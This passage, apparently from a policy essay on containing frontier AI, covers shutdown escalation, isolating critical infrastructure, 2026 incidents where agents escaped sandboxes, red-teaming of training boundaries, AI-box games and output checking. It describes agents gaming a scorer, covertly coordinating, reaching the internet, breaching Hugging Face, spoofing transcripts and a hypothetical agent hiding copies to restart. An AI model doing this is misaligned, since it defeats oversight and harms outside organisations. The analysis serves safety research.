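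Class 0 responses disrupt no more than a single data centre, for example by isolating a system or shutting the building down. Class 1 involves wider restrictions, such as closing whole regions of a cloud service, cutting network connections or disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity. It would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control altogether. In general, he wants officials to use a class of response only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the response would.

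He expects few incidents to fall just above Class 0. Once a system has spread beyond one data centre, it has probably made copies or begun to coordinate with other agents, so closing two or three buildings is unlikely to be enough. Keeping an incident on machines that the operator can identify is therefore very valuable. The staff of a sealed site could cut its power without disrupting a nearby hospital.

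A capable system that has just escaped still depends on particular computers, because it hasn't yet set up others to fall back on. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the "self-exfiltration window". Isolation can lengthen it. An egress cap like the one described earlier would increase copying time from hours to years, though it would not slow a small piece of malicious software as much.

Stopping an AI system does not get rid of it once copies exist. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue agent that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments start to relax their emergency measures, the program restarts the agent, which has now learned from its first attempt. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the damage, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials reconnect everything after containment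 alone, the agent could start again. They could leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts they would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

Operators can prepare for some incidents by installing automatic shut-offs, as stock exchanges and nuclear plants do. Gruetzemacher recommends these "circuit breakers" mainly for accidents, and wants them to disconnect the AI system if they fail. Against a system that deliberately resists, he prefers increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until investigators verify that the threat is gone. Both measures should be easier at a sealed site, where one organisation controls the power and the cables, than across thousands of computers in several countries.

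The case for buying time is strong, but it rests on reasoning and comparisons with other fields, since nobody has yet had to recover from the worst incidents Gruetzemacher describes. He also sets aside the problem of detecting these incidents. Extra time helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and operators might see no reason to cut the power if a model behaved well inside the site while hiding a fault in its outputs.

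### Why governments lose options once a dangerous model exists

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. His main point is that governments can restrain training much more easily than inference. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could watch for large training runs. If a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, inspectors also have to worry about every small cluster that could run it.

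A company could delete every copy of the model and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Training normally creates many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save further copies along the way. Even tamper-proof records would not rule out that somebody had recovered the weights from physical signals given off by the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and rates developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

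He thinks containing a model gets harder at each later stage. While one developer holds the model, a government can monitor that developer's computers and watch for leaks, though a copy may have got out before the monitoring began. If the developer has shared the weights with a limited group, the authorities might prevent further copying but would struggle to confirm that they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it may be effectively impossible to stop them from running the model. A model that can copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to remove.

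Isolation can help keep a model at the first of these stages, where governments still have a reasonable chance of acting. It cannot return them to the position they were in before the model existed. Barnett concludes that avoiding dangerous models would be far less costly than trying to contain them, which is a serious objection to any plan to build the most capable models and then isolate them.

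The strength of this objection depends on how much certainty a government wants. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance. A well-run sealed site may be enough for a government that only wants to reduce the chance of a leak. A government that needs to convince a rival that no hidden copies exist would need much more, including a way to inspect the site and to track chips elsewhere. Barnett recommends starting on chip tracking and monitoring now, because nobody knows in advance which model will turn out to be too dangerous.

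### Disconnecting power, water and payments

Another approach is to disconnect the systems that an AI might attack. Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, argued for this in a conference speech covered by the Czech trade magazine Computertrends in *Firma řízená agenty* ("A company run by agents"). According to the article, he regards limiting what models can reach as an engineering problem with known solutions, whereas he sees making them trustworthy as a research problem with no deadline.

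Vaughan would remove from the public internet only those systems whose takeover could endanger many lives. His list covers systems that control electricity grids, water supply, sewage treatment and air traffic, settle national payments, dispatch emergency services, and command weapons. These systems would keep running. He argues that they used to be fairly safe because a skilled person might need weeks to find one badly configured machine, and that AI has removed this protection.

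His first rule is that nothing may enter a critical system from outside. Critical sites would communicate over private lines, and any data that had to leave would pass through a data diode, a one-way link. He dismisses the objection about cost by pointing out that energy companies own so much spare optical fibre that they rent it out. His second rule bars AI from the isolated network. A model outside could read the data sent out, but could not operate a valve or send a command back.

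Vaughan accepts that an air gap would not stop an intelligence service with an agent inside, and cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that got into a disconnected Iranian nuclear facility. He thinks disconnection is still worthwhile because an attacker would again need a person, a plan and physical access. He responds to the objection that operators already isolate these systems by saying that many only believe they do. He says attackers hit more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, without needing AI, because the controllers were online through mobile modems with default passwords.

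In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing system stopped fuel deliveries in the United States, although the pipeline's controls were unharmed. Computertrends reports that Vaughan takes this as a reason to isolate only systems that could cause physical harm. But that rule would have left the billing system online, so fuel deliveries could still have stopped.

He also cites nuclear power as a precedent, saying that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a data diode or an air gap between reactor safety systems and outside communications. This overstates the binding rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires plant operators to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks and to use several layers of defence. It does not mention data diodes or air gaps.

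*Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft guide from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes an acceptable design with five levels of protection, in which data may flow only outwards from the two most protected levels, preferably through one-way links enforced by hardware. The NRC issued the final version in February 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Operators may use other methods that meet the NRC's rule, and *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), another NRC draft guide, repeats that such guides are not regulations.

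Vaughan is closer to the truth about what plants do. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, says in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that plants isolate their critical safety and security systems from the internet, using air gaps among other methods. The precedent shows that operators of dangerous equipment can work this way, even though the rule lets them choose the method.

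Unlike isolating the AI, disconnecting a target such as a water system protects it from any model that attacks over the internet, including stolen models, foreign models and open-weight models that no policy can recall. An operator can also do this without waiting for AI companies or other governments to agree. Disconnection therefore covers much of the danger from models acting over networks, along with cyberattacks by members of the public, thieves and the operators of sealed sites.

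Vaughan's proposal would do nothing against an engineered disease or a persuasive lie. It also would not stop a model from helping to design a successor or from copying itself across ordinary cloud servers, which he would leave online. His ban on AI inside critical networks reduces the danger from a model's outputs but does not remove it, because engineers could still install software that a model had written elsewhere. The NRC guide recognises a similar difficulty with updates, which plants have to bring in past the data diode and check for known malicious software. That check could miss a fault that nobody has seen before.

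The two forms of disconnection also support each other during an incident. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power so that they can shut down networks if an AI system escapes. If power stations and waterworks could already run without the internet, officials could cut network connections with much less fear of causing deaths.

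## Whether barriers have held in practice

The second premise is that engineers can build barriers that hold, but several failed in 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests, and an OpenAI model got online again in September, after the company spent weeks strengthening its defences. All the OpenAI barriers were software running on infrastructure with some connection to the internet, so their failures are better evidence about sandboxes than about sealed buildings.

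The public record is also incomplete, and the gaps are hard to correct for. It includes only failures that a company or a victim noticed and disclosed, so a model that escaped unnoticed would not appear in it. Nobody publishes data on how often sandboxes work. The known cases can therefore show how barriers fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

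In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and intended the agents to work alone. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach a shared internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet.

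OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in earlier training runs had used this service as a message board, leaving files for one another from 12 May. On 26 May an agent exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

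On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI's security staff blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. By 8 July agents had found another way online through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board.

Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

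OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents were involved from 7 to 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

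The agents were trying to cheat on the test and do not seem to have been seeking freedom for its own sake. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Some had read online that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, and agents shared this on the message board. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

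Impossible tasks probably made this worse. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot succeed honestly and rarely gives up will keep trying other methods, including attacks on its own sandbox. Some agents refused to join in, and a few took steps to stop others from transferring private data. But a barrier has to withstand even the least scrupulous agent, and here the other agents could read what that agent had learned.

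Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert when staff saw unusual use of credentials. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and that day they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

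OpenAI was running these models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without its monitoring of models' written reasoning. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

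The replay favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. Monitoring also depends on authentic records, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI recommended that developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

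Over the following month, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring too, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored inference. It told staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

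### Misconfigured tests and deliberate internet access

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests and says malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic has since reported that Claude took unintended actions against other outside bodies, including some US government websites. Those disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

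Misconfiguration is a more ordinary problem than the flaws OpenAI's agents exploited in July. Engineers can fix a flaw in a program once for everybody who uses it, but somebody has to configure each new test correctly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes a post in which an OpenAI security engineer pointed out that a large laboratory has thousands of researchers building and changing these test environments. Even a very low error rate would leave gaps in the isolation of some of them.

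A cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an idea of what models do when there is no barrier to the internet. The test began on 25 July in simulated networks. AISI told the agents to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden answer, specified which networks they could attack, and named several systems that were off limits. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

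AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had allowed. OpenAI reports that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the other 17 involved models from another laboratory. The agents could get online without defeating a barrier because AISI had relied on an instruction instead, so the results don't show whether a sandbox would have held. They do suggest that telling a capable agent what to leave alone is a poor substitute for a sandbox, at least when the agent's job is to break into systems and its usual filters are off.

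### The run that took hours to stop

OpenAI's next failure happened on 20 September. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was working offline, and the search tool OpenAI had supplied found nothing useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model then tried to reach ordinary search engines, but the barriers blocked it. It then discovered that a misconfigured network service was passing messages to the outside, and used the service to question a public chatbot.

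OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay of the July attack, because OpenAI could not have tuned the monitoring to an incident that had not happened yet. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, and somebody cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

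If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, the run went on for about five times as long as it should have. The consequences were trivial because the model only asked a chatbot for help with a puzzle. But two and a half hours is slightly longer than a thief would need to copy out the trillion-weight model in the earlier example over an uncapped 1 Gbit/s line. The September model's connection was probably far too limited for that, but with a better one, an alert in the first 15 minutes would have been of little use to an operator who could not act on it.

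OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It added blocks at two independent points, restricted the faulty service to approved uses, and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also built a central system, the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is built into the machinery that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build a working off switch. This should solve the mechanical part of September's problem, but a person or an automatic system still has to give the order, and the automatic system failed in September.

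### Training on a stored copy of the web

The September model had found a gap in a system that OpenAI announced a month later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then OpenAI had restarted training and had replaced live internet access in all frontier training and most evaluation with what it calls an "offline world".

The offline world is a stored copy of the web, but agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, so they can practise searching and using applications. They may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI requires the boundary to hold even when agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it" (quoted by IANS). What happened in July justifies this standard, which is much higher than protecting against an agent that crosses the boundary by accident.

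OpenAI enforces the boundary in layers. Each task runs in a restricted software container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the task from the real one. OpenAI also checks identities, filters traffic, divides the network into segments and cuts the whole cluster off from the public internet. Another system is supposed to halt any run that does something dangerous.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had reduced the number of outside connections after July but kept some for measuring performance, recording activity and checking identities. Staff need these to run an experiment and see whether it is working. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. "Offline" therefore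 refers to limits on what the model is allowed to do, since the building it runs in is still connected to the outside.

### What red-teaming found

OpenAI tested the boundary by having teams of its own agents attack it. The agents worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure and received its code and configuration details, which an ordinary attacker would have to discover. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and exchanging information between tasks that should be separate. The agents ran on OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

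OpenAI wrote, as quoted by Business Standard, that the agents found flaws in "almost every one" of the remaining support connections, and these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. Agents also escaped from virtual machines. Some communicated between supposedly isolated machines through shared hardware, the general kind of side channel that Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine to prevent.

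OpenAI summarised the results more reassuringly. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Both statements can be true, because an agent might still have found a difficult route, or one that would have set off an alarm. OpenAI was therefore relying partly on detection, and the September run had shown that a breach can be detected without being stopped.

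Some made-up figures show why a handful of support connections can matter so much. Suppose a site has ten, and each has a 90 per cent chance of containing no flaw that an agent could use. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. If each connection has a second barrier behind it, also with a 90 per cent chance of being sound, an agent needs both barriers on the same path to fail. That has a 1 per cent chance on each path, so the chance that every path stays closed rises to about 90 per cent.

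That improvement depends on the two barriers failing independently. In July they did not, because one shared service let agents reach both one another and the internet. OpenAI said in August that it was building controls so that the failure of one service would not by itself give access to the internet. In September, a single misconfiguration seems to have been enough to give access. The other way to improve the odds is to have fewer connections. With three connections instead of ten, each with only one barrier, the chance that all are sound would be about 73 per cent.

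OpenAI repaired the flaws it could, tightened the network restrictions and added checks for covert communication between agents. It told suppliers about flaws in their products and contributed repairs to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, which should benefit other organisations that use the same software. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all of the repairs, so it is uncertain how complete they are.

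Red teaming can also miss weaknesses that a more capable attacker would find. OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may discover weaknesses that its present ones missed. This matters especially during training, because the model being contained may become more capable than any model used to test the barrier. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by recommending that developers also red-team with saved versions of the model still in training, after checking that this is safe. OpenAI has also set aside computing power to run the attacks continuously.

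### When the internet comes back

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. It has not specified which improvements would justify wider access, though it has said that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. The nearest thing to a test is its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. These now include large-scale red-teaming. But The Indian Express reports that OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when OpenAI has improved enough to justify wider access, and a company under commercial pressure could decide that it has.

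Anthropic had moved first, announcing limits on internet access on 9 October for internal evaluations, in which researchers test a model's abilities and behaviour. Press accounts differ on the extent of the change. The Tribune called it a restriction on internet access, TechCentral.ie says Anthropic disabled live web access for internal evaluations, and InfoCom says it began limiting access for its newest models. On any of these accounts, the measure covers less than OpenAI's, which applies to frontier training as well as most evaluation, but it does cover the kind of work in which Anthropic's models had breached the three organisations.

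By 18 November, OpenAI had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors them in most settings, including all internal use that involves tools. The same policy lets employees give a model much wider access once it has passed a safety review and moved from research into internal use. This access may include the internet, the company's messages, its code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that the risk rises at this stage and relies more on alignment and monitoring to control it.

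### What the failures imply for a physically separate site

OpenAI's agents reached the internet over existing connections, in July through a service that fetched software and in September through a misconfigured network service. Neither flaw would have got them online at a site with no outside connections, so these failures do not show that an air gap would have failed too. An air gap is also easier to check than software barriers, because an inspector can look for cables and radio transmitters, while software may contain flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

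However, the agents also did a great deal inside OpenAI's own systems, and much of it probably did not require an outside connection. They shared discoveries across sandboxes, took control of a shared service and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. Agents in the red-teaming exercise escaped from virtual machines. Agents in a sealed building could do all of this, and might then alter the activity logs or interfere with the software that checks outputs before release. A data diode or a hardware cap on outgoing data should keep working, because an agent cannot reverse the diode or raise the cap by taking over a computer. Output inspection may be less robust if it runs on machines that the agents can reach. That is a good reason to give logging and inspection their own hardware, as RAND's division of a site into separate realms would allow.

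The cases also provide little evidence about whether barriers prevent theft. They test barriers against a model that is already inside, whereas an intelligence service has to get in and can use bribery and burglary as well as hacking. A site could pass all of OpenAI's red-team tests and still lose its weights to a disloyal employee who copies them onto a drive.

No AI company has publicly reported training a frontier model behind a complete air gap, so there is no record of success to compare with the failures. The connections that OpenAI kept suggest why an air gap would be difficult. Without them, staff would have to read logs, check identities and repair faults on site, so research teams would have to move to the data centre. Staff would be tempted to ask for exceptions to avoid this inconvenience. The shared service that failed in July was itself an exception, which OpenAI had made so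 that agents could install software.

Staff at an air-gapped site would carry such software in and the results out by hand. Attackers have used human help to get past air gaps before, as with Stuxnet, and a model might look for such help too. During the July attack, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the other agents to consent or object on ethical grounds. Another agent told it not to send the email. A model behind an air gap would have more reason to consider asking people for help, since the staff would be its easiest way of reaching the outside.

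## What leaves through the permitted channel

A sealed model still affects the world through its answers, so operators would have to make those answers safe before releasing them, as premise 3 assumes they can. Sceptics worry that a capable model would persuade its guards to let it out, or would give them something whose harm they could not recognise. Most of the experiments concern persuasion, but a hidden fault in something useful the model produces is probably the harder problem.

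### Oracles and Alice

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. An AI in a sealed site with a permitted channel would be much the same. They hoped that limiting what an AI does might be easier than giving it safe goals, which had proved harder than researchers expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers. For example, a health ministry that asks how to stop an epidemic and follows the answer will move vaccines and money around the country as the oracle advised.

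Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them would make the AI safe but useless. Once anyone uses the AI to change the world, they argue, it can also change the world for the worse. They imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, who hopes to build miraculous new technology with its help. She would have to carry out many steps that she did not fully understand, so the AI would in effect be acting through her.

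Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate Alice, but their argument does not require it. Even if she were loyal and careful, she might build a machine with a purpose she couldn't see. They compare inspecting a superintelligence's invention to inspecting a device made by aliens who have good reason to trick you.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the two extremes, but many arrangements fall between them. For example, an operator could let the model answer only multiple-choice questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one plan from about a million (2 to the power of 20), but only from plans the operators already had. A channel that carries blueprints is far more useful and dangerous. The argument also depends on Alice acting without understanding. If she builds only what she can verify, the AI can do much less through her. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt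 that she could verify the inventions people most want from such an AI, so the disagreement is largely about how much of AI's value lies in things people can check.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who said they would refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it told them. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper. Yudkowsky lists two games from that year, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He had agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they did not let him out, but both did.

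After the second game he wrote down the rules. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking until time is up. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI within the game, the AI player decides what the test shows. Both players must agree before either reveals anything beyond the outcome.

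In the supplement, Yudkowsky says that he persuaded a gatekeeper who had bet $20 against him, and that the gatekeeper paid. Those stakes match neither of the 2002 games as he described them at the time, so he may be recalling a different game. Other people have since played, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing.

Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. He kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read them and insist that they would have resisted, but the secrecy also prevents others from learning what persuaded the gatekeepers. It might have been an argument that a real AI could use, or something specific to the game, such as a wish to make other people take the danger seriously. He also agreed to play only with people who advocated boxing and said they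 could not imagine being persuaded. Such people may be unusually stubborn or unusually willing to follow a strange argument, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

The rules also differ from the conditions at a well-run site. One gatekeeper has sole authority and may not consult anyone, whereas the Guillotine design would need five of seven administrators to agree before relaxing a restriction. Real staff could also end the conversation or test the AI's claims. On the other hand, the AI player is only human. More seriously, the AI player does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a device that a real AI could use to escape, so the games provide no evidence about the danger facing Alice.

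### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

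The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, could spend paid time researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later showed 43 of them how the AI had argued and what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
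|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

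The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

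These results do not show that a sealed model could persuade its guards to release it. Shifting someone's view of a British policy by 13 points falls far short of persuading a trained employee to break a security rule. Staff at a sealed site would also know they were talking to an AI and could consult colleagues and take a day to think, whereas the participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI and had no colleagues to consult. Expertise may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

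But staff would also work with the model for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations on a subject would sustain or compound the effects. The model might learn what appeals to each staff member, although the evidence on personalised messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts an experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive with another that found only small effects. The top tier would also contain stronger models than those in these experiments, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

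The findings apply more directly to staff who review outputs than to staff who guard the building. A reviewer who has to approve a long, fluent report by the end of the day may be little better than the participants at spotting false claims. Operators could cap the length of answers, give reviewers plenty of time, and bar the people who approve outputs from chatting with the model.

### A proof that no checker can be perfect

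Even a reviewer immune to persuasion would need a way to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can do this for every program, even with a perfect definition of harm.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for all programs. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction. The program would stop if predicted to run forever and run forever if predicted to stop, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

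Alfonseca and colleagues, who circulated a version of their proof in 2016, show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when given input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
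3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful step. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I.
4. Anyone with the procedure Harm could now solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but its relevance to a sealed site depends on the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Their ideal checker must therefore approve every harmless program and block every harmful one. A real barrier can block any program it fails to verify. If its verification method is sound, it never approves a program that breaks the safety rule, and the proof implies only that it will sometimes block a harmless one.

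Suppose a site releases only programs without loops that finish within 1,000 steps. A computer can easily confirm that a program meets this rule, and every program that meets it will stop. HaltHarm would fail this check whenever T contained a loop. The checker would then block it without working out whether T stops, but it would also block most useful software.

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the article, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable". If the worry is that the algorithm might never finish, the operator can solve this with a time limit, blocking any output the algorithm has not verified within, say, an hour.

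Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need to run unrestricted programs and take in data about the whole world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could prove how the model itself will behave. But a site can also check the model's output, which may be much simpler than the model, as when a model with a trillion weights writes a twenty-line program.

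The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also pointed out, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the proof does not rule out practical work on safety. Operators face a more basic difficulty than undecidability, because nobody has the perfect definition of harm that the proof assumes. A real checker, like the formal proofs in RAND's design, can only confirm that a program meets its specification.

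### Results that are easier to check than to produce

Some answers take far more work to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. A data centre that released only answers of this kind could check that they were correct without trusting the model's motives.

Checking outputs before they leave the data centre is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and it suits a barrier that blocks by default. How much checking achieves depends on the output. Mathematical proofs are close to the ideal case, software is harder to check, and drugs are harder still.

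### A machine-checked proof

A computer can check a proof if somebody writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't, however convincing it looks to a human reader. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the proofs contained "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step.

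In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release resembled a permitted channel in one respect, since mathematicians received the results but could not use the model. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI said some of the others might contain errors.

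The difference matters because a computer can check a finished Lean proof much faster than a person can check a manuscript. OpenAI said an average result took computing time equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If that average applied to every manuscript, the whole set would have taken about 2,200 hours, not counting failed attempts. A mathematician who spent two working weeks checking each manuscript would need about 32 years to check them all. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

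Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what mathematicians think it means. If a definition accidentally describes objects that do not exist, a proof about all of them will be valid but worthless. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model itself translated the August arguments into Lean. A careful site would therefore have a person read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

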